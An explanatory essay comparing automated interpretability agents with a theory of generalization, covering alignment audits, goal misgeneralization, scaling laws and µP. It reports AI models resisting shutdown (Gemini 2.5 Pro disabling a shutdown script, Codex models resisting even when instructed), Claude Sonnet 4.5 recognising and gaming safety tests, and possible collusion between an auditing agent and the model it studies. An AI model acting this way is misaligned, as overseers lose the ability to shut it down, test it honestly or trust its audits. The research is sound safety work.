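# Automated interpretability agents as a substitute for generalization theory

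## What the agents do and what a theory of generalization would supply

An automated interpretability agent is a language model that uses tools to study another model. It forms hypotheses about how that model works, runs experiments on it and reports an explanation. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology introduced agents under this name at the end of 2023, and *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes the work for a general audience. A generalization theory would start from a network's data, architecture, training objective and optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) and derive how the trained network will behave on inputs outside its training. Nobody has such a theory for large language models, and researchers disagree about how far the agents' findings could make up for its absence.

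Suppose a lab has trained a coding assistant and tested it on thousands of ordinary programming tasks. A customer now wants to give the assistant control of live servers, which neither the training data nor the tests covered. The lab can already use interpretability agents to inspect the trained model and report what they find inside it. The alternative is to derive from the training records what sort of behaviour the training must have produced, but that requires a theory of generalization, and no existing theory can answer this kind of question for a model of this size.

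### What there is to inspect

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a long list of numbers, called activations. A feature is a pattern in these activations, often a direction in the space they span, that researchers take to represent a concept, such as a curve in an image. Researchers would like each neuron to represent one feature, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025, *Unboxing the Black Box*). The usual explanation is that a network has more features than neurons, so it represents them as overlapping directions.

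A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If x is a list of m activations, the autoencoder learns a dictionary D with n columns, usually many more than m, and a list of coefficients r, nearly all zero, such that Dr comes close to x. Each column of D is a candidate feature, and somebody has to find out what it responds to.

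A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. In one much-studied task, the model should complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John handed a drink to" with "Mary". Researchers have published a circuit for this task in the small language model GPT-2 Small. It consists of 18 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another, sorted into six groups by function.

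Evidence that a component matters comes largely from activation patching, which measures a component's causal effect by replacing its output with its output on another input. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka describe a procedure with three runs. The experimenter first runs the model on a clean prompt and stores the activations, then runs it on a corrupted prompt, for example one with the names changed, so that the model no longer gives the right answer. The third run uses the corrupted prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites one component's output with the stored value from the clean run. If the right answer comes back, that component carries something the task needs. The experimenter can also do the reverse, putting an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run to see what breaks.

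### The loop and the jobs

Unlike a program that summarizes data, an agent chooses its own next experiment, using each result to form, test and revise hypotheses. In Gordon's example, researchers built an artificial neuron that responds to ground transportation. The agent cannot see inside the neuron and can only feed it words. It tries "tree", "happiness" and "car", finds that "car" produces the strongest response, and then tries planes and boats to find where the response stops. Because the researchers built the neuron, they can compare the agent's description with the correct one. On that first benchmark, agents using the language models of 2023 failed to describe almost half of the functions accurately.

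The most common job researchers now give such agents is labelling features. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) built an agent that takes a proposed label and writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. It runs them through the model, scores the label on seven measures and revises the label where it scored worst. In one case, the agent changed a feature's label from expressions of knowledge and understanding in technical troubleshooting to informal French phrasing in that setting. Anyone relying on the earlier label would have expected English help-desk text to activate the feature and missed its main trigger.

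Other agents are given a known circuit and only have to explain it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 a list of components known to take part in a task, 20 example prompts, and tools that include activation patching and a display of where each head attends. In each round, the agent reads the latest results, states three to five hypotheses that could explain them, and proposes the next experiments with its reasons. It settled on a description of each component after an average of 4.5 rounds and about 14 tool calls. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) sets a similar task but also requires the agent to work out what the circuit as a whole is for.

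The alignment audit, a systematic investigation of whether a model has hidden or unintended aims or behaviours, is the job closest to the lab's problem with its coding assistant. When Gordon wrote, auditing was still a goal for the MIT group. An auditing agent may have black-box tools, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box tools, which read or change its internals. To score an audit, researchers need to know the right answer in advance, so they deliberately train a behaviour or objective into the model (a planted behaviour) and see whether the agents find it.

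### Two meanings of generalization

In its older sense, generalization means accuracy on unseen data of the same kind as the training data. Classical learning theorists studied when a system trained on a finite sample will do well on further samples from the same source, and a test on held-out examples measures how well it does. Generalization can also mean how a model's learned aims and habits extend to situations unlike those it learned them in, as with the coding assistant on the live servers.

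Langosco, Koch and colleagues gave the standard example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to get there reliably, even on newly generated levels, so by the older measure it generalized well. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the enemies and obstacles competently, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had learned something like "move right", which earned the same reward during training as "get the coin". Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the fault much rarer.

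Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which the agent keeps its abilities in the new setting but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) widens the definition to any learning system and adds the condition that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contrasts it with capability misgeneralization, where the system is incompetent in unfamiliar settings. Langosco and colleagues regard goal misgeneralization as the more dangerous failure, because an incompetent system causes accidents, while a competent one can use its abilities to pursue the wrong goal.

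Worries about hidden goals concern the second sense because the usual tests cannot detect the problem. A wrong aim survives training when it produces the same behavior as the right one on everything the training covers, and a test drawn from the same material will miss it too. More generally, *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) argues that two networks can perform equally well on the training set but compute their answers in essentially different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. The paper holds that the data shape structures inside the model, and that those structures determine how it generalizes. It adds that most current alignment methods work by adjusting the training data, which means that developers are changing the data without knowing much about the structures through which it affects generalization.

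### Three kinds of prediction, on one toy model

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment small enough to show what different forecasts would look like. The researchers trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to accept or reject strings of parentheses. Half the training strings were properly nested, like `(())`, and the other half had unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. Two rules fit all of these examples. The counting rule accepts any string with as many closing parentheses as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. The rules therefore disagree on strings such as `))((`, which only the counting rule accepts.

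Every model reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the training kind, but the models behaved differently on the separating strings. Some counted, some came close to applying the nesting rule, and 18 relied only on the first symbol, a shortcut that none of them used on familiar strings. The models differed in depth (one to three layers), number of attention heads per layer, strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), and the random seeds that set the initial weights and the order of the data.

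A within-model prediction is a correct forecast of how an already trained model, or a part of it, will act on new inputs or under an intervention. Here an investigator runs one trained model on familiar strings only and looks for an attention head that reliably distinguishes positions where closing marks outnumber opening ones from the rest. If the model has such a head, the investigator predicts that the model will follow the nesting rule on the separating strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, this prediction was right 96% of the time, but it identified only 68% of the models that followed the rule. Human researchers found this sign, but it is the kind one would ask an agent to look for.

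When Li and colleagues flattened the attention of the models with one type of these heads, those models followed the nesting rule more closely than before. The head's presence predicted that a model would follow the rule, even though the head interfered with following it. A correct forecast about new inputs therefore does not guarantee a correct forecast about an intervention, even within a single model.

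An across-model prediction is a correct forecast about a second model (another seed, size, checkpoint or recipe) from findings on the first. Finding that one parenthesis model checks nesting doesn't guarantee that a model trained with the same settings and a different seed will too. In the most extreme cases, changing only the initial weights or the data order shifted accuracy on the separating strings by more than 90%. The inference from one seed to another is safe for one-layer models trained with weight decay, since every one of them learned to count.

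A prediction from the training setup correctly forecasts a model's properties before the training run. The regularity about one-layer models would allow such a prediction for another one-layer model. Li and colleagues tried to predict more generally, with a statistical fit that used only depth, width and weight decay. They scored the fit by the probability that it ranks a random nesting model above a random non-nesting one, so 0.5 is chance. On new models whose settings were in the data used for the fit, it scored 0.95, better than inspecting the attention heads. On a combination of depth and weight decay absent from that data, it scored 0.54, while inspecting the heads still scored 0.73.

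This does not show that inspection is better than theory, because Li and colleagues could not have used either the fit or inspection to predict, before training anything, which rule a new kind of network would learn. The fit summarizes completed runs and doesn't explain why a shallow network with a weight penalty should prefer counting. Inspection requires a trained model, and it interprets each new model with a rule drawn from other models.

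### What a theory would add

A theory would have to derive a network's aim from its architecture, data, task and learning rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that all four can be inspected. It is hard to work out how they interact over a long training run. The theory they expect would make quantitative predictions that experiments can refute, and would mostly describe averages and other coarse statistics. Their programme leaves open whether such a coarse description could ever identify an aim like "move right".

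Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give an example of what a derivation about competing solutions looks like, from a field called singular learning theory. Take two solutions to the same training problem: U, which is simple and slightly inaccurate, and V, which is complex and accurate. Write L for a solution's average error and λ for a measure of its complexity. After n examples, the logarithm of the odds in favour of U is approximately

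n(L_U − L_V)(−1) + (λ_V − λ_U) log n.

The first term counts against U because U makes more errors, and it grows in proportion to n. The second counts in favour of U because U is simpler, but it grows only with the logarithm of n. The simpler solution can therefore win when there are few examples, but the more accurate one must win once there are enough. If the simpler solution is misaligned, the formula describes how a model could settle on the wrong aim even though the data favour the right one. The result holds for idealized Bayesian learning, and its extension to the way labs train networks is a hypothesis. But it is the kind of result a theory of generalization would supply, because it predicts which solution training will favour from the amount of data and the properties of the candidates.

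Agents could replace a theory of generalization in two ways. Their findings could add up to predictions from the training setup, or someone could show that labs do not need such predictions because it is enough to do within-model prediction afresh on each finished model. Most people who build agents make a weaker claim than replacement. Simon and colleagues expect interpretability and theory to help each other rather than compete, with interpretability as the biology of deep learning and theory as its physics.

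In *Position*, a paper on what a science of AI would require, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose three signs of progress. Researchers should be able to predict from the training setup how a property of the model will turn out, during the run or, better, before it starts, as scaling laws already allow for a model's average error. They should be able to intervene on training by noticing when a run is heading somewhere undesirable and redirecting it. And they should be able to design training by choosing the desired properties in advance and constructing a procedure that reliably produces them.

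Predicting training is almost the same as predicting from the training setup, except that the forecaster can also look at early stages of the run. The other two abilities, intervening in a run and designing one, depend on prediction. Redirecting a run requires some idea of where it would end with and without the change, and designing one means working backwards from the desired result to the setup. Agents might well help with intervention, because a lab could use them to inspect a half-trained model, but the lab would still need a way to connect their findings to the end of the run.

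Biderman and colleagues treat all three abilities as signs of understanding but warn against mistaking them for understanding itself. A researcher can predict results by fitting a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying many, without knowing why it works. The fit to the parenthesis models was a predictor of this kind, excellent for the settings used to fit it but not for a new one.

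## The case that studying each model with agents is enough

The lab with the coding assistant has to decide about one model. If agents could find out reliably what that model will do on live servers, the lab might manage without a theory of generalization. Different researchers supply different parts of the argument for this view, which has five premises:

1. Safety decisions concern particular models, so a reliable inspection of each model would serve without a general law.
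2. Labs can repeat the inspection on every new model, at falling cost.
3. The limit on inspection is the time of human researchers, and agents remove that limit.
4. A theory may not mature before the decisions are due.
5. Many case studies may add up to regularities, which would supply some of what a theory promises.

The argument does not strictly need the last premise, because a lab that can inspect every model well enough before release does not need to find regularities across models.

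### Inspecting the model at hand

The best-known description of such an inspection is in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wants a "brain scan" for AI that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, from a tendency to lie to weak safeguards. Developers would use it roughly as doctors use an MRI, scanning the model, treating what they find and scanning again. He argues that they need to look inside because a deceptive model's outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, just as a person's answer is unreliable when you ask whether he is a terrorist.

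Two of Amodei's remarks support the case for doing without a theory of generalization, though he does not argue against one. First, he thinks of neural networks as grown rather than built. Developers set the conditions of training, but the mechanisms that emerge are hard to predict, as with snowflakes or economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. If the comparison holds, even a good theory might not tell a lab what is inside a particular model. Second, he complains that worries about deceptive or power-seeking AI have rested on vague theoretical arguments about what training might encourage, which some people find compelling and others laughable. He thinks decisive evidence of danger is most likely to come from interpretability.

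Researchers who study the internal mechanisms of networks have recently divided over how much understanding to aim for. Simon and colleagues distinguish an ambitious camp, which hopes for a full explanatory theory, from a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions in particular cases. The pragmatic camp's main statement is Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and his team published at the end of 2025. The team used to aim for complete reverse-engineering of networks, but gave that up because progress was disappointing and because it came to think partial understanding was enough to be useful.

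Nanda's team bases its argument on a problem Anthropic had while testing Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests had dropped to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognizing tests and chose the most ethical action when it did. Anthropic's researchers took two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user, and computed the difference between the activations they produced. They then subtracted this difference, called a steering vector, from the model's activations and reran the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

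The researchers understood little of what was happening inside Sonnet, but they still partly repaired the tests before the model's release. Nanda (2025) adds in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that aiming for near-complete understanding had been no use for this problem. His team acknowledges that the vector might carry something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but thinks this unlikely. Even so, the episode is a good case for inspecting the model at hand, because the question concerned one model and came up shortly before release, and nobody had a law of training that could answer it.

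But the argument needs inspection reliable enough to justify releasing a model, and the pragmatic camp promises less than that. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people "muddle through", provided they combine interpretability with other techniques. In a companion to the pragmatic statement, the Google DeepMind team describes interpretability as good at qualitative insight but weak on completeness and precision. The team therefore prefers to investigate single incidents, for example by asking whether a model that put a security hole into important code was scheming or just confused.

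The team tried this on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was solving maths problems on a computer when it learned that a shutdown would come before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read its written reasoning and guessed that it was confused about which instruction took priority. To test the guess, they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini then always complied.

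This was a correct within-model prediction, but the team started from something the model had already done. A lab that wants to release a coding assistant usually has no incident to explain and wants to know that there is nothing to find. The team concedes in a footnote that its approach does not solve the problem of a model that seems aligned but could be deceiving its developers. The parenthesis models showed the same gap on a small scale, since about a third of those that followed the nesting rule lacked the telltale attention heads. A tendency that appears only after a rare trigger could likewise leave no sign an inspector knows to look for.

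A lab also has to make some decisions before there is a model to inspect, such as which training data to use, whether to start an expensive run, and how to prepare security for the result. It could inspect the previous model or an early stage of the run, but it would then have to predict how well those findings carry over to the final model.

Nanda's team mentions AI control, rather than interpretability, as a way to avoid the problem of generalization. Control researchers assume that a model may be misaligned and try to get useful work out of it under safeguards that would stop it from doing serious harm. They test the safeguards by measuring how well a model can subvert them when it tries, which doesn't require knowing how training shapes behaviour in new situations. The team adds that interpretability tools lack this advantage because they depend on properties of the model's internals.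 So the clearest case in these posts for managing without a theory is a case for control, with agents in a supporting role. When a monitor flags something suspicious, an agent could investigate it more cheaply than a person.

### Repeating the inspection on every model

Labs release new models often, and fully auditing each one takes researchers a lot of time. Anthropic gives this as one of its two reasons for building the three auditing agents it introduced in 2025. As development speeds up, labs have more models to audit and more to check in each. Researchers working without agents may fall behind, but a lab can run many agents at once.

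The MIT group had similar reasons two years earlier. Gordon writes that most successful interpretability experiments had needed a lot of human oversight, and that explaining every computation in a model as large as GPT-4 would almost certainly take more automation. The group also wanted a more general tool than the specialized models that earlier researchers had trained on human data solely to label neurons in vision models. An agent built on a language model could combine results from many kinds of experiment and perhaps invent new ones. The group hoped to use such agents to audit systems such as those for driving or face recognition before deployment, with human scientists still providing oversight.

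The number of things to explain in each model favors using agents. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and he suspects that even a small model may have a billion or more concepts. A person who spent ten minutes on each of the 30 million features would need about 2,500 working years. Anthropic used an AI system to help label the features. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found only a small number of circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

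Anthropic also builds agents to measure how much an audit misses. A human auditor can search a model for a planted behaviour only once, because afterwards he knows the answer, and expert auditors are too few and too uneven in skill to produce meaningful statistics. An agent can repeat the search from scratch any number of times, so researchers can compare how often it succeeds with and without a given tool. This matters more to the argument than speed, because a lab can rely on an inspection only if it knows the error rate. So far the agents miss a good deal, and the rates come from planted behaviours, which Anthropic warns may not be representative of behaviours in real models.

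Agents have also shifted some of the demand for human time instead of removing it. Anthropic built an agent that looks for troubling behaviour in hundreds of parallel conversations, and a person then has to read the many transcripts it flags. Somebody also has to check the agents themselves. The team at Google DeepMind worries that a highly capable agent might collude with the model it studies. It suggests using weaker, better trusted models for well-defined tasks, which would make the agent less capable than the model it studies.

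It is harder to say whether each model will take less work to study. The team expects agents to keep improving and calls today's "the worst they will ever be". But models are also getting harder to inspect. Most techniques examine a single pass through the network, which can involve about 100 sequential steps in a model with about 50 layers. The team estimates that the same model can take about 100,000 sequential steps while writing 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of reasoning. It doesn't yet know how to give a satisfying account of the computation in such cases.

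Amodei also advises developers not to use inspection results too many times in one training run. He wants inspection to work like a held-out test, which stays informative only while developers avoid training against it. If they repeatedly scan a model and adjust its training until the scan comes out clean, they may end up selecting for models that pass the scan. Cheap agents would make this more tempting. A lab that did it would need to know whether training had removed the problem or only the sign of it, which is a question about what training does.

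Some people hope to automate research as a whole, a view that Biderman and colleagues call automation as scientific progress. AI systems would generate hypotheses and run experiments, and humans would not have to understand their insights as long as the process reliably produced better models. Biderman and colleagues reply that this risks confusing optimization with understanding. If the research process becomes a black box, developers iterate faster on models whose failures they still understand poorly. This objection is weaker against an interpretability agent that reports its hypothesis in plain language, because a person can test the hypothesis. It still applies if a lab acts on the agent's conclusion without testing it.

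Simon and colleagues answer the related objection that human work on theory is pointless because AI will understand itself before people understand it. They think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI than from AI alone. They add that safety will require some human oversight, and that a theory people can follow would help with it.

### What can be ready in time

Theorists dispute the argument that theory will take too long less than any other part of the case. Simon and colleagues accept that building up to large language models will be hard and take considerable time. They list ten open problems that they expect theory to solve in the next decade, such as deriving the exponents of scaling laws in advance. None of the ten is about forecasting a model's aims. In 2025, Amodei thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could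 exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.

Nanda's team wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and particularly values work that pays off within two to five, in case artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives that early. Even if AGI is twenty years away, the team distrusts long-term bets without intermediate tests, and it likens basic science without clear milestones to "fumbling in the dark". In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that this thinking steers people away from important discoveries, and asked what Newton or Darwin would have done if they had considered only plans they expected to work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

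But inspection has to meet the same deadline. Amodei bets that within five to ten years it will reliably diagnose even very advanced AI, which may be too late by his own timeline. Anthropic's nearer goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. The slowness of theory is a good reason to work on inspection now, but it isn't evidence that inspection will be good enough.

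Nanda's team makes a recommendation about what the next researcher should work on, and doesn't claim that theory is useless. It agrees that ideally some fraction of the field should do curiosity-driven basic science, though its members disagree about how much. It would welcome a complex method from singular learning theory if it verifiably worked. It also grants that more foundational science of deep learning might look more reasonable to anyone who expects transformative AI to be wildly different from language models.

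Biderman and colleagues answer two other arguments from practical need. The first, safety pragmatism, holds that researchers should reduce harm now by adjusting models after training, because models will be deployed before they are better understood. They accept that such measures are often necessary. But they blame many recurring failures, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), on the habit of repairing finished models, which does not lead to designs that would prevent those failures. They want a science of training to supplement the safeguards. Their reply accepts urgency as a reason to inspect models and denies only that inspection is enough.

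Engineering sufficiency is the broader view that large experiments, benchmarks and later fixes are enough as long as systems keep improving. Biderman and colleagues reply that these methods work, but locally and opaquely. Without predictive theories, developers cannot anticipate failures, their fixes don't reliably generalize, and success at one scale offers limited guidance at the next. For example, they note that the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men when users asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the bias in the model. A defender of inspection can accept this example, since inspecting the model might have revealed the remaining bias. The point about scale is harder to answer, because a lab can't inspect a larger model until it has paid to train it.

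### From case studies to regularities

If findings about many models could be combined, they might give a lab some warning about the next one. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* records an early form of this hope. Olah, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought that much better transparency tools might let developers design systems deliberately instead of trying techniques until something worked, because they would understand why their models worked and how to improve them.

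Something similar has happened on a small scale. Simon and colleagues credit interpretability researchers with discovering phenomena that theorists then tried to explain. Examples include induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and the wave-like features that networks develop when they learn certain algebraic tasks. Both findings contributed to theory by giving theorists something definite to explain, but they did not replace it.

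Findings can accumulate only if they hold in models other than the one studied. Biderman and colleagues point out that most studies of circuits examine a single model, often at a single point in its training. In the shutdown experiment, for example, one instruction made Gemini comply every time, but the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with that instruction. Nanda's team could not investigate these closed models properly and could only speculate that a model specialized for coding might be drawn to a shutdown script as a kind of puzzle.

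The pragmatic camp does not expect much accumulation of this sort. The team at Google DeepMind thinks that most insights into models far from future systems are not directly useful and mainly show which methods work. Researchers it supervised had found features that indicate whether a language model knows facts about a given person or thing. The team valued this finding more as evidence that sparse autoencoders can find unexpected things than for what it revealed about made-up answers. If the team is right, a lab would gain better tools from each round of inspection but would still have to describe the next model from scratch.

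The team also suspects that networks combine some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, with a long tail of messy heuristics. It attributes interpretability's successes to the legible structure and sees little progress on the heuristics. If behaviour in unfamiliar situations often depends on the heuristics, regularities drawn from successful case studies will not account for that behaviour.

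*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post critical of the movement, adds that when researchers have to compete with methods that don't look inside the model, the work that survives is whatever performs well enough against them, whether or not it produced understanding. Nanda's own example partly supports this. Sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector from one pair of prompts at suppressing test awareness in Sonnet, but the vector's success didn't explain why training had made Sonnet so good at spotting tests.

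## The case that only a theory of training can predict what training produces

Inspecting the finished Sonnet model can at best describe how good it is at spotting tests. Explaining why training made it so good requires studying the training run. Biderman and colleagues base their case for studying training on this difference. An explanation of why a model gave a certain answer covers one set of weights, while an explanation of why training produced the habit applies to every model the process yields, including models nobody has trained yet. Their example of a good prediction is Darwin's. In 1862 he came across an orchid with a nectar spur nearly 30 cm long and concluded that Madagascar must have a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Somebody found the moth more than four decades later. Biderman and colleagues complain that AI researchers describe finished models in great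 detail but rarely predict what a model will do.

Neither they nor Simon and colleagues quite claim that only a theory can make such predictions. An argument for that stronger claim would start with the decisions a lab makes before it has a model to inspect. The lab needs a reason to think the next model will continue the pattern of earlier ones, and a theory of training would supply one. The argument's weak point is that fitted curves can also make forecasts, and the field's best-known success relies largely on them.

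### Learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and thirteen colleagues named the theory they expect "learning mechanics". Mechanics in physics describes how forces move objects, and learning mechanics would describe how gradients move a neural network's weights during training. Gradients give the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the error fastest. The researchers want the theory to start from a first-principles description of training, make testable quantitative predictions, and be explicit about where it breaks down. They offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging.

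Theorists can solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that, under suitable starting conditions, such a network learns each pattern in the data independently of the others. With two layers, if s is a pattern's strength in the data and a is the strength the network has learned so far, a grows at a rate proportional to a(s − a). Growth is slow while a is near zero, then speeds up, and levels off as a approaches s. The network therefore learns strong patterns first. If it starts at a = 0.001, it learns half of a pattern of strength 3 in less than 40% of the time it needs to learn half of one of strength 1. A theorist can work out this order from the data before training begins.

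Theorists also study networks of infinite width, where they can describe the neurons as a population rather than individually. Two kinds of training appear in this limit. In lazy training, each weight barely moves and the network keeps the features it started with, but the tiny changes add up to a large change in the output. In rich training, the features adapt to the data. The scale of the network's output at the start determines which kind occurs, in finite networks as well as infinite ones. In one demonstration, a network of 200 neurons was trained to imitate a network of three. When its output was multiplied by 0.1, its neurons turned until they lined up with the three, but when the multiplier was 30, they hardly moved, although the error still fell.

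Some laws come from experiment, and theorists explain them later. One concerns sharpness, which is the curvature of the error at the current weights, in the direction where it curves most. When researchers train a typical network on its whole dataset at every step, the sharpness climbs to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate (which sets the size of each step), and then stays there. With a learning rate of 0.01, they can expect it to settle near 200. The value 2/η comes from how training behaves near the bottom of a bowl with curvature c, where each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If c is greater than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step lands further away on the other side. In a real network, these growing swings push the weights towards flatter regions, and the sharpness falls again.

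The other two lines of evidence are that theorists can partly separate the effects of training settings such as learning rate and width, and that differently trained networks often develop similar representations, though how similar depends on the measure. In all this work, theorists do predict results from the training setup, but the quantities they predict are far from anything a lab would ask about its coding assistant. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that each solvable nonlinear model describes one part of the dynamics and that no common framework has emerged. Sceptics point out that decades of work have produced no theory. Simon and colleagues reply that successful deep networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and inexpensive, and that the major sciences usually took several decades too.

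### A forecast with numbers

Labs already forecast one property of large models before training them. This is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of unseen text. A loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about e⁻², or 14%. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters (adjustable weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

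L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss remaining with unlimited model size and data, and the other terms are the loss added by a finite model and finite data. The published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a graph and obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

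Hoffmann and colleagues went on to train a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion in all. It lies well beyond the models used for the fit, in both size and data. For Chinchilla, the corrected formula gives

1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.97.

The original constants give about 1.92. The totals are close, but the two fits imply different training runs. With the corrected constants, doubling either the parameters or the tokens would lower the loss by about 0.017, so Chinchilla's size and data are in balance. With the original constants, doubling the tokens would lower it by 0.025 and doubling the parameters by 0.018. A lab following the original fit would therefore train on about 70 tokens per parameter instead of 20.

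The original team's fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them. The same fault made the team's margins of error so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs, by Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate. Later checks have had mixed results. The reported parameter counts of all 50 models listed in the original paper differ from the standard formula, by 7.4% on average. The key results still hold, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in another of the team's three fitting methods, arguably the most widely used one.

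Forecasts of loss have nevertheless been accurate on new runs. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a scaling law for models of particle physics data, then tested it on five larger models. These used up to 113 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and all five had losses within 1% of the forecast. Accuracy also depends on the formula. On the 112 highest-compute runs of a language-model suite, a revised formula in *Skaling* (2026) had an average error of 0.60%, about a quarter of the Chinchilla formula's.

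A formula that predicts loss accurately can still give a poor estimate of the compute needed to reach a given loss. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of runs and looked for constants that fit them at least as well as the standard procedure's. The alternatives' estimates of the compute needed for a target loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this spread comes from imperfect fitting, but in an artificial example two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed 75-fold. Small differences in predicted loss correspond to large differences in compute because loss falls very slowly at large scale. The two Chinchilla forecasts are only 0.05 apart, but under the corrected formula a lab would have to use about ten times the compute to lower the loss by that much.

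Nobody can yet reliably derive the exponents in scaling laws for realistic networks. Simon and colleagues compare these laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which were also discovered before anyone could explain them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" that may fail beyond the scales people have tried.

So the field's most successful forecast from the training setup does not depend on a theory of why it works. *Meta Models* (2026) compares forecasts of the losses of seven runs with up to 333 times the compute of the largest run available for fitting. The plain Chinchilla formula missed by 0.149 on average, and the forecast by the team that trained the models missed by 0.018. A general-purpose statistical network that learned to correct the formula from each run's settings missed by 0.009, but its error rose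 to 0.053 when it had no formula to correct. The formula made the network's forecasts much more accurate, even though nobody had explained why the formula holds.

### How a learning rate carries over from a narrow network to a wide one

Maximal update parameterization (µP) is a better example of applied theory, because its rules came from a derivation. It addresses the problem of choosing a learning rate. If the rate is too high, training becomes unstable, and if it is too low, the network learns slowly. Labs find a good value by trying many, which is too expensive to do on their largest models. Under ordinary settings, a value that suits a small network doesn't suit a large one. In a simple image classifier, the best learning rate changed about tenfold as the width (the number of neurons per layer) increased from 256 to 8,192.

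*Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses a very small network to show where the trouble comes from. The network has one input x, one output and n hidden units. Each unit has an incoming weight u and an outgoing weight v, and the output is x times the sum of the n products uv. Under ordinary settings, the u's start at a typical size of 1 and the v's at 1/√n. The products have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about 1 in size at any width.

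One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes each v by θu and each u by θv, where θ depends on the training example and the error but not on the width. The sum of the new products then includes θ times the sum of all the u². Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and their sum is about n. The step therefore changes the factor that multiplies x by about 100θ in a network with 100 hidden units and by about 10,000θ in one with 10,000, so a learning rate that suits the narrow network makes the wide one diverge.

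A lower learning rate everywhere would stop this, but some parts of a transformer, such as the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token at the input), would then hardly learn, because they change by the same amount at every width. µP therefore scales each layer separately. In the small example, it starts the v's at size 1/n instead of 1/√n, divides their learning rate by n and multiplies the learning rate of the u's by n. After one step, the sum of the u² contributes θ(1/n)n, which is θ. The sum of the v² contributes θn(n/n²), which is also θ. The total change is about 2θ whether the network has 100 units or 10,000. Since the output now responds to the base learning rate in the same way at every width, the best base rate should stay roughly the same.

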